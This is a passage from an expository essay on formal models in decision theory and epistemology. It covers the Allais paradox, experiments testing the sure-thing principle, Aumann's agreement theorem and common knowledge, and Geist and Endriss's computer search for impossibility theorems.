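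A defender of expected utility can try to include this disappointment by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as worse than plain nothing. Let *v*, the value of 1 million, be 0.9, and let the worse outcome be worth −0.2. The gamble is then worth 0.801 + 0.1 − 0.002 = 0.899, just less than the certain million. The 10% chance of 5 million is still worth 0.1 and the 11% chance of 1 million is worth 0.099, so both of her choices now maximise expected utility.

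This is like the job candidate who insisted that "A, when I could have kept A for free" is different from plain A. That distinction may describe some people correctly. But if we are allowed to redescribe the outcomes whenever someone seems to break an axiom, nobody can ever break one, and we can no longer use the axioms to advise anyone.

Other theorists changed the formula instead. In a theory the economist John Quiggin published in 1982, the weight given to a prize depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible prizes. Luce (1990) describes a related theory in which the weights also depend on how each outcome compares with the status quo.

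In a simple version of such a theory, we start with the utility of the worst prize and add each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. A certain improvement counts in full, and an uncertain one counts for less than its probability. With *v* = 0.5, we get these values:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1² × 0.5 | 0.500 |
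| Gamble | 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 11% chance of 1 million | 0.11² × 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 10% chance of 5 million | 0.10² × 1 | 0.010 |

She therefore makes both of Allais's choices, as would anyone in this theory whose *v* is between about 0.33 and 0.83. If we used the chances themselves instead of their squares, the theory would reduce to expected utility, and she would take the gamble.

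The same numbers illustrate a drawback. Suppose that before she chooses between the certain million and the gamble, she can find out for free whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets a million whatever she chooses. If it is, she chooses between a certain million, worth 0.5, and a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million, worth (10/11)² or about 0.83, so she would take the chance. Looking first therefore gives her the same odds as the gamble, which she values beforehand at 0.495. That is less than the 0.5 she gets by taking the certain million without looking, so she would pay a little not to find out.

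By Good's theorem, an expected utility maximiser who updates properly never has to pay to avoid free evidence of this kind. The woman who cares about safety wants to bind her later self, as Ulysses did. She can reply that she will make a plan and stick to it, or that the payment is a reasonable price for peace of mind. But she didn't learn of that price from her liking for the certain million. If she still wants the million after seeing both the tickets and this calculation, it is hard to say what mistake she is making.

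### Putting the argument to people

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has suggested testing whether a choice is rational by showing people what they chose and seeing whether they regret it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had done something like this in 1974. They asked 29 people to make choices of Allais's kind. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, and those who obeyed it read an argument for Allais's position. When they chose again, violating the principle was still the most common response. But the sample was very small, and the choices were hypothetical.

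In a much later experiment at the University of Osnabrück, 147 people took the same test online and were paid according to one of their choices, drawn at random.

| First choices | Number of people | Argument they read | Number who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the principle | 60 | Savage's | 32 |
| Obeyed the principle | 87 | Allais's | 33 |

The number of violators went from 60 to 61, but the kind of violation changed. At first, people were about as likely to show the reverse of Allais's pattern, which has no well-known defence, by taking the gamble and then the 11% chance. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators followed Allais's pattern and 11 the reverse. The arguments seem to have removed much of the confusion and left a real disagreement.

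Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers, and Allais's argument led 36% of its readers to adopt his pattern. The experimenters thought Allais's argument was more persuasive because more people switched from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern than the other way, but more people had read Allais's argument. Some readers may also have been willing to follow any argument an experimenter showed them.

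Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took Savage's remark about correcting an error as their starting point and tested it differently:

1. Subjects decided which general rules they wanted to follow. If someone selected transitivity, for example, and chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her.
2. They chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, which the experimenters had designed to make violations likely.
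3. If their choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the conflict. They could then change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were.

The rules included six standard axioms and a reversed version of each. Under reversed transitivity, for instance, someone who chooses A over B and B over C would choose C over A. Subjects selected the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, 60% of subjects selected all six axioms.

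In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who had selected an axiom they wanted to follow broke it about as often as people who hadn't. When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases they kept both. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, but warn against assuming that they always are.

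They also ran a shorter experiment online, in which people with *lower* scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. This result is only suggestive, but it doesn't fit the idea that people stick with choices that violate an axiom because they haven't thought hard enough.

### Why the experiments differ

The results differ from Slovic and Tversky's partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck averaged over six axioms, some of which hardly anyone disputes. In their experiment, 83% of subjects wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and three quarters of those then broke it. Of those who broke it, only 34% changed their lottery choices to fit the principle, while 16% gave it up. The argument for the principle persuaded a larger share of violators in Osnabrück.

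The experiments also differed in who could reconsider their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did so only if they had broken a rule they wanted to follow. Those whose choices already fitted the rule were given no reason to break it. Slovic and Tversky's design gave such people Allais's argument for breaking it. In Osnabrück, that argument led about as many people to start breaking the rule as Savage's argument led to stop.

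*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also points out that Nielsen and Rehbeck described the axioms abstractly and asked people to endorse them before showing them the lotteries, while the other approach confronts people with the issue directly. The sure-thing principle looks harmless as a rule to ignore whatever two options share, but it is more troubling to someone who can see that following it may cost her a guaranteed million.

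People often don't know what a principle commits them to until they see a case, so we shouldn't trust the abstract judgement more just because no prize is there to distort it. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle also sounded reasonable until Christensen applied it to the drug LSQ, and nobody thinks we should dismiss that case because it counts against the principle.

Much of the case for the sure-thing principle is that people find it compelling when they think about it, so it matters that many who have read the argument don't, even though a vote can't settle whether reason requires the principle. The money pumps and the losses from staying ignorant give it some independent support. Expected utility is a useful way to find inconsistencies for someone like Savage, who would rather change a choice than give up the principle. But if someone remains unconvinced, the conflict between the theory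 and her Allais choices shows only that she rejects one of its axioms.

### What disappears from the map

A formal theory can also mislead by leaving something out, which is harder to notice because no theorem contradicts an intuition. The economist Paul Krugman described such a loss in the 1990s, using a friend's history of European maps of Africa.

Fifteenth-century maps got distances and coastlines badly wrong, but they showed a good deal of the interior. Some of this was nonsense, such as people with mouths in their stomachs, but it also included real rivers and cities that travellers had described. Over the following centuries, the coastlines became much more accurate, and mapmakers began to require reports from reliable observers with proper instruments. They no longer drew a river because someone had heard of one several days' journey beyond the desert. This removed true reports along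 with false ones, and the interior became largely blank. By the end of the nineteenth century, explorers had filled it in again far more accurately. The higher standards eventually led to better maps, but for a long time they also made people forget things they had known.

Krugman thought the same had happened in his own field. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a poor country might have to build many industries at once. A single new shoe factory would struggle, because its workers would spend only a small part of their wages on shoes. If many factories opened together, their workers could buy one another's goods. The argument depends on economies of scale, meaning that large factories produce more cheaply than small workshops. Economists of the time had no convenient way to model competition between firms with economies of scale. As they came to expect a model behind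 every argument, they stopped paying attention to Rosenstein-Rodan's.

Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a formal version in 1989. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people divide their spending equally among ten goods. A villager makes one unit a day and sells it for 1. A factory needs 20 workers before it can produce anything, and each additional worker makes two units a day. The factory charges the same price as the villagers but has to pay workers 1.5 a day to attract them.

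| | One factory opens | All ten factories open |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in each factory | About 72 | 100 |
| Units each factory sells | About 103 | 160 |
| Wages each factory pays | About 107 | 150 |
| Profit of each factory | About −4 | 10 |

No factory is worth opening alone, but all ten are worth opening together, because their wages and profits provide the income to buy everything they make. The model shows that Rosenstein-Rodan's argument was coherent, although for decades economists had no place for it in their models. The model doesn't prove that any particular country is poor for the reason he gave.

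The mapmakers were right to want better evidence, but harm came when people took a blank space to mean that nothing was there. Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's personal trainer have the same numbers in Carroll and colleagues' model, so a reader could make a similar mistake and assume that the two cases don't differ. People who see a difference may not be able to say exactly what it is, but that is a reason to keep looking for it and doesn't show that it is absent.

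## Why formalising produces new results

A theorem can surprise the person who wrote its axioms, even though the axioms already imply it, because nobody sees everything that follows from what they accept. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

An exact model can show more than the informal idea it came from. Conditions that each look harmless can together have a surprising consequence, as when O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated agent sees the worst film because she foresees her own weakness. A proof can show that a conclusion depends on an assumption nobody had mentioned. For example, the claim that free evidence never hurts holds only if the agent is sure to respond to the evidence properly. A representation theorem can reveal a quantity that appears in none of the axioms, such as the possible future tastes that Kreps derived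 from a ranking of menus. And once an idea is written as an equation, people can recognise it in another subject, which is how Armstrong came to apply the farmer's rule about credences to an artificial agent's goals.

One of the most surprising joint consequences came from making the phrase "I know that you know" exact.

### Everyone knows, and everyone knows that

Suppose every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who has. The fact is mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it. If a student then mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

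The higher levels affect what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a version of an old puzzle. Cathy, Mark and Jennifer have eaten barbecued ribs, and Cathy and Mark have sauce on their faces. Each of the three can see the others' faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face.

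At the first ring, nobody moves. Cathy then reasons that if her own face were clean, Mark would have seen no sauce anywhere, concluded that he was the messy one, and reached for a napkin. He didn't, so she must be messy too. Mark reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring they both wipe their faces.

The cook told them only that someone was messy, which all three could already see. But before he spoke, Cathy thought she might be clean, in which case Mark would have seen two clean faces. So she didn't know that Mark knew someone was messy. If all three had been messy, everyone would have known that everyone knew, but Cathy wouldn't have known that Jennifer knew that Mark knew, and they would have needed three rings. Each extra messy diner adds one more level of knowledge that people have without the announcement, but the next level is always missing, so the definition can't stop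 at any particular level.

But nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with this in *Convention* (1969) by looking for something public, such as the cook's announcement, that generates all the levels at once. Everyone must have reason to believe that the announcement happened. It must also give everyone reason to believe that someone is messy and that the others have reason to believe the announcement happened. If people also share standards of reasoning, and know that they do, all the higher levels follow. Lewis meant reasons that people could act on if they thought about it, so they don't have to think through every level. He later regretted the name "common knowledge", because what people believe in this way needn't be true.

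### Agreeing to disagree

The mathematician Robert Aumann defined common knowledge independently and drew a consequence from it that few people had expected. We can prove it with a raffle. The organiser picks one of these 16 squares at random, each equally likely, then tells Ann only its row and Bob only its column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Win | – | Win | – |
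| Row 2 | – | Win | – | Win |
| Row 3 | – | – | Win | Win |
| Row 4 | – | – | Win | Win |

The rows are Ann's information partition. They divide the possibilities into groups, and she knows only which group contains the truth. The columns are Bob's partition. Ann and Bob also have a common prior, meaning they had the same credences before the organiser told either of them anything. Their posteriors are their credences afterwards. Suppose the organiser picked the square in row 1, column 1. Ann's posterior for a win is then 1/2, because two of the four squares in her row are wins. Bob's is 1/4.

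To find out what is common knowledge, we start from the true square and add every square that Ann can't rule out, which gives all of row 1. Then we add every square that Bob couldn't rule out if any of those were the true one, and repeat both steps until they add nothing new. Here we end up with all 16 squares. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout the resulting set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* contains a proof that this matches the endless series of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Ann's posterior of 1/2 is common knowledge, because it would be 1/2 in any row. Bob's posterior isn't, because it would be 3/4 in column 3 or 4.

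In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. The grid therefore can't be redrawn so that Ann's 1/2 and Bob's 1/4 are both common knowledge, because every row would need two wins, making eight in all, while every column would need one, making only four in all.

The general proof is the same count with probabilities. Let A be the event, and let M be the set of possibilities we reach by adding squares. M consists of whole groups R₁, R₂ and so on from Ann's partition. If her posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value *q* in each of these groups, so

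P(A | M) = P(R₁ | M) × *q* + P(R₂ | M) × *q* + … = *q*

M also consists of whole groups from Bob's partition. If his posterior is *r* in each of them, then P(A | M) = *r*. They started with the same prior, so P(A | M) is the same for both, and *q* = *r*.

This is the same equation as the farmer's, with rows and columns in place of survey results. It also resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. The economist Michael Bacharach used a principle of that kind to extend Aumann's theorem from credences to decisions. If two doctors follow the same procedure, and the procedure satisfies the principle, it can't be common knowledge between them that one would operate and the other wouldn't.

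The conclusion is startling because Ann and Bob needn't have told each other anything about what they saw. Their evidence may be quite different, yet common knowledge of just the two numbers is enough to make the numbers equal. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall that when they came across Aumann's paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

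### Talking until they agree

Ann and Bob begin with different posteriors, which is possible because Bob's isn't common knowledge. Suppose they now take turns stating only how likely they think a win is.

| Speaker | Credence in a win | What the other learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this in any row |
| Bob | 1/4 | The column is 1 or 2 |
| Ann | 1/2 | The row is 1 or 2 |
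| Bob | 1/2 | Nothing more |

Ann gives the same answer twice, but only the second helps Bob. When she gives it, she knows that the column is 1 or 2, so she would have said 0 if the row were 3 or 4. Her answer therefore rules out those rows. This leaves Bob with two squares in column 1, one of which is a win, so he changes his answer to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possibilities is finite. Only so many possibilities can be ruled out, so eventually neither person's statements rule out any more. Their credences are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that, for any number of steps, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last step and then agree.

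Ann and Bob can agree without having learned everything they could from each other. They settle on 1/2, but if she had said "row 1" and he had said "column 1", both would have been certain of a win. Cases like this are rare in a mathematical sense, because they depend on exact ties. If the squares had slightly unequal probabilities, each row would usually give a slightly different credence, and Ann's first number would reveal her row. This is less reassuring about people, who don't state their opinions precisely enough to show such small differences.

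Two people can also learn from each other when they already agree. In an example from an online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, someone flips a coin twice. The coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and don't know whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin realises that she may have seen a different flip, and his confidence rises to about 94%. He treats her number as a clue to what she has seen, as Ann and Bob do with each other's numbers. Splitting the difference, as a negotiator might, would have left Benjamin at 90% and taken Ann and Bob to 3/8.

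### Why people go on disagreeing

When scientists or jurors still disagree after a long argument, a record of what they said can't prove that they broke any of Aumann's conditions. In "Rational Dialogues", Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the beginning of a perfectly rational conversation. Two people could say 1/4 to each other four times in a row and then both say 3/4. The only restriction is that if one of them claims to be certain, the other must agree at once.

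Aumann's theorem therefore applies only when the discussion is over and both people know it. In *We Can't Foresee to Disagree*, the economist Robin Hanson asks how often conversations reach a point where everyone is sure that nobody has changed their mind since last speaking. He offers a variation that doesn't need such an ending. If two people are ideal Bayesians, the first can't publicly predict whether the second's next estimate will be higher or lower than his own. In the raffle, Ann expects Bob to say 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, which averages to her own 1/2. Real people often make such predictions. A woman may be able to tell her brother, correctly, that he will always think a new tax less likely to work than she does.

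The economist Stephen Morris set out the argument that apparently rational people who openly disagree must have different priors, because with a common prior they couldn't openly disagree. Such disagreement happens constantly, so if the argument is right, the assumption of a common prior, which economists often make, is a bad one. But Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates by conditionalization, that they update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Lederman gives examples in which two people share a prior and still agree to disagree because one of these further conditions fails.

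In one example, someone draws a number from 1 to 6, and two people, Evens and Odds, each have a credence that it is even. Evens's prior always treats all six numbers as equally likely. She learns whether the number is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, so her credence is always 1/2. Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and his prior depends on which. If it is in the first group, his prior is the same as hers, and his credence is 1/3. If it is in the second, his prior makes 5 four times as likely as any other number, and his credence is again 1/3. So it is common knowledge that her credence is 1/2 and his is 1/3. Suppose the number is 1. Then they have the same prior, and both know it. But Odds can't rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Evens couldn't rule out 4, where his prior would differ from hers. So it is not common knowledge that they have the same prior.

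The example shows that Morris's argument needs another premise, although it is strange for someone's prior to depend on which number comes up, and few quarrels can arise in exactly this way. People defend common priors by saying that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. This implies at most that they have the same prior, not that they know this about one another, or know that they know it.

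The raffle relied on the same conditions. When Ann repeated "1/2", Bob changed his mind because he trusted her to have worked out what his 1/4 implied. If he had suspected that she was just being stubborn, her repetition would have given him no evidence about the row, and he would have stayed at 1/4 even if his suspicion was wrong. In most lasting disputes, this trust is probably the first condition to fail. Whether or not people start from the same prior, they rarely assume that everyone involved is reasoning well, and they are often right not to.

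### Letting a computer look for contradictions

If surprises come from joint consequences of assumptions that nobody has worked out, a computer should be able to find some. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, tried this on the problem of ranking sets of prizes. An agent will get one prize from a set, but she doesn't know the odds and can't choose which prize she gets. Suppose she prefers a car to a motorbike, a motorbike to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a skateboard. How should she rank {car, skateboard} against {motorbike, bicycle}?

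Here are four conditions that her ranking might satisfy:

- **Dominance.** Of any two prizes, getting the better one for certain beats not knowing which she will get, and not knowing beats getting the worse one for certain.
- **Independence.** If one set is better than another, adding the same new prize to both doesn't reverse their order.
- **Caution.** A middling prize for certain is better than a set containing one better prize and one worse.
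- **Improvement.** If a set has two prizes, replacing the better one with something better still improves the set.

Each sounds reasonable for a cautious person, but no transitive ranking satisfies all four:

1. By caution, {motorbike} ≻ {car, bicycle}. Add the skateboard to both, and by independence {motorbike, skateboard} ≽ {car, bicycle, skateboard}.
2. By dominance, {bicycle, skateboard} ≻ {skateboard}. Add the car to both, and by independence {car, bicycle, skateboard} ≽ {car, skateboard}.
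3. By improvement, {car, skateboard} ≻ {motorbike, skateboard}.

By transitivity, {motorbike, skateboard} is better than itself, which is impossible. Three economists had published these four conditions in 2000 as an exact description of a ranking that compares sets by their worst prizes and then by their best. Another economist pointed out in 2003 that this ranking violates independence, but he did not prove that no ranking could satisfy all four conditions. Geist and Endriss's program found that result.

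Geist and Endriss first proved that for axioms of a certain logical form, a contradiction that arises with some number of prizes also arises with any larger number. They therefore only had to check small cases. For a fixed number of prizes, whether one set is at least as good as another is a separate yes-or-no question for every pair of sets. With eight prizes there are 255 sets and about 65,000 such questions. The axioms become constraints on the answers, and a standard type of program called a SAT solver can determine whether any combination of answers satisfies them all.

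A computer search checked about a million combinations of 20 axioms from the literature for contradictions, with each number of prizes up to eight. At one second per check, this would have taken about 100 days, but it took roughly one day because the program skipped any combination that contained one already known to be contradictory. It found 312,432 contradictory combinations, which reduced to 84 minimal theorems, meaning that the contradiction disappears if any axiom is removed or the number of prizes is reduced.

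Computers had already helped with theorems in this area. In 2007 and 2009, researchers used proof-checking programs to verify Arrow's theorem, which states that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies certain natural conditions. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin reduced the theorem to the case of two people and three options, then used a SAT solver to check that case. These projects mostly started from a theorem someone had already stated, whereas Geist and Endriss's program also produced the statements.

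The search relied on axioms that economists had proposed over several decades and that Geist and Endriss coded by hand. They had to leave out one well-known axiom because their formal language couldn't express it. They also had to decide which of the 84 results mattered. Two were already known, and many others were variations on known theorems or followed directly from other results on the list. One was obvious because it combined caution with its opposite. One of the new results assumes that adding a better prize improves a set, but not that adding a worse prize makes it worse. Few people would want the first assumption without the second, so the resulting contradiction hardly matters. A more interesting result doesn't need any form of dominance, unlike every earlier impossibility theorem that Geist and Endriss knew of.

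Their program also made it much easier to find short proofs like the one above by hand, because they knew in advance which axioms clash and with how many prizes.

### What about the failures?

The successes of Turing, Aumann and the others are poor evidence of how often making an idea exact produces new results, because people remember these cases for having succeeded. Someone who spends years trying to define a concept and fails has little to publish, and textbooks won't mention the attempt.

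Geist and Endriss's search avoids part of this problem because it recorded every contradiction within its limits, however dull. The result supports the claim that consequences are hard to foresee, since specialists had spent decades on ranking sets and found only a few of the impossibility theorems that their own axioms implied. It also shows that new theorems can be easy to produce without adding much. The search found around 80, of which perhaps three or four are worth remembering. Of the six that Geist and Endriss set out in full, one follows from another. The search still leaves out axioms that failed early, because the 20 it used had lasted long enough to appear in a survey of the field.

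Some formal results only restate their assumptions. Briggs's corrected version of Reflection holds by definition, and McGregor and colleagues can attribute a goal even to a stone. Such results can still be useful, but they aren't discoveries about belief or stones.

Defenders of formal work fairly point out that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and nobody takes this as a reason to stop doing experiments. One success in a thousand may justify the other 999 attempts if it is as valuable as Turing's. But an experiment that contradicts a theory gives people a reason to drop the theory, whereas people can go on proving valid theorems from a consistent set of definitions that describes nothing.

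Another reply is that people can learn from failed formalisations. Hempel's absurd result about confirmation led Carnap to separate two senses of the word, and the failures of van Fraassen's principle led Briggs to the conditions it was missing. But people noticed these problems because the formal version clashed with a judgement they were confident about. A bad definition is much harder to detect when people have no firm judgements to compare it with.

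A fair count would have to start with attempts rather than results. Researchers could take every project in some field that set out in a given year to define an everyday concept, including rejected papers and abandoned grants, and check what had become of them twenty years later. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as success. To measure surprise, they could show specialists a list of axioms, ask them which combinations they expect to be contradictory, and only then run a search like Geist and Endriss's. Importance is harder to measure, but they could check whether a result survives small changes to its assumptions, and whether it ever led anyone who didn't work on the theory to change a decision or a belief. They would also need to know what people had learned about the same concepts, with the same effort, by arguing in ordinary language or running experiments.

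Without such a count, the evidence supports a narrower claim than enthusiasts make. People are bad at seeing what their assumptions jointly imply, so an exact version of almost any rich idea is likely to surprise them. The successes alone don't show how often the surprise is also an important truth about belief, choice or agency.
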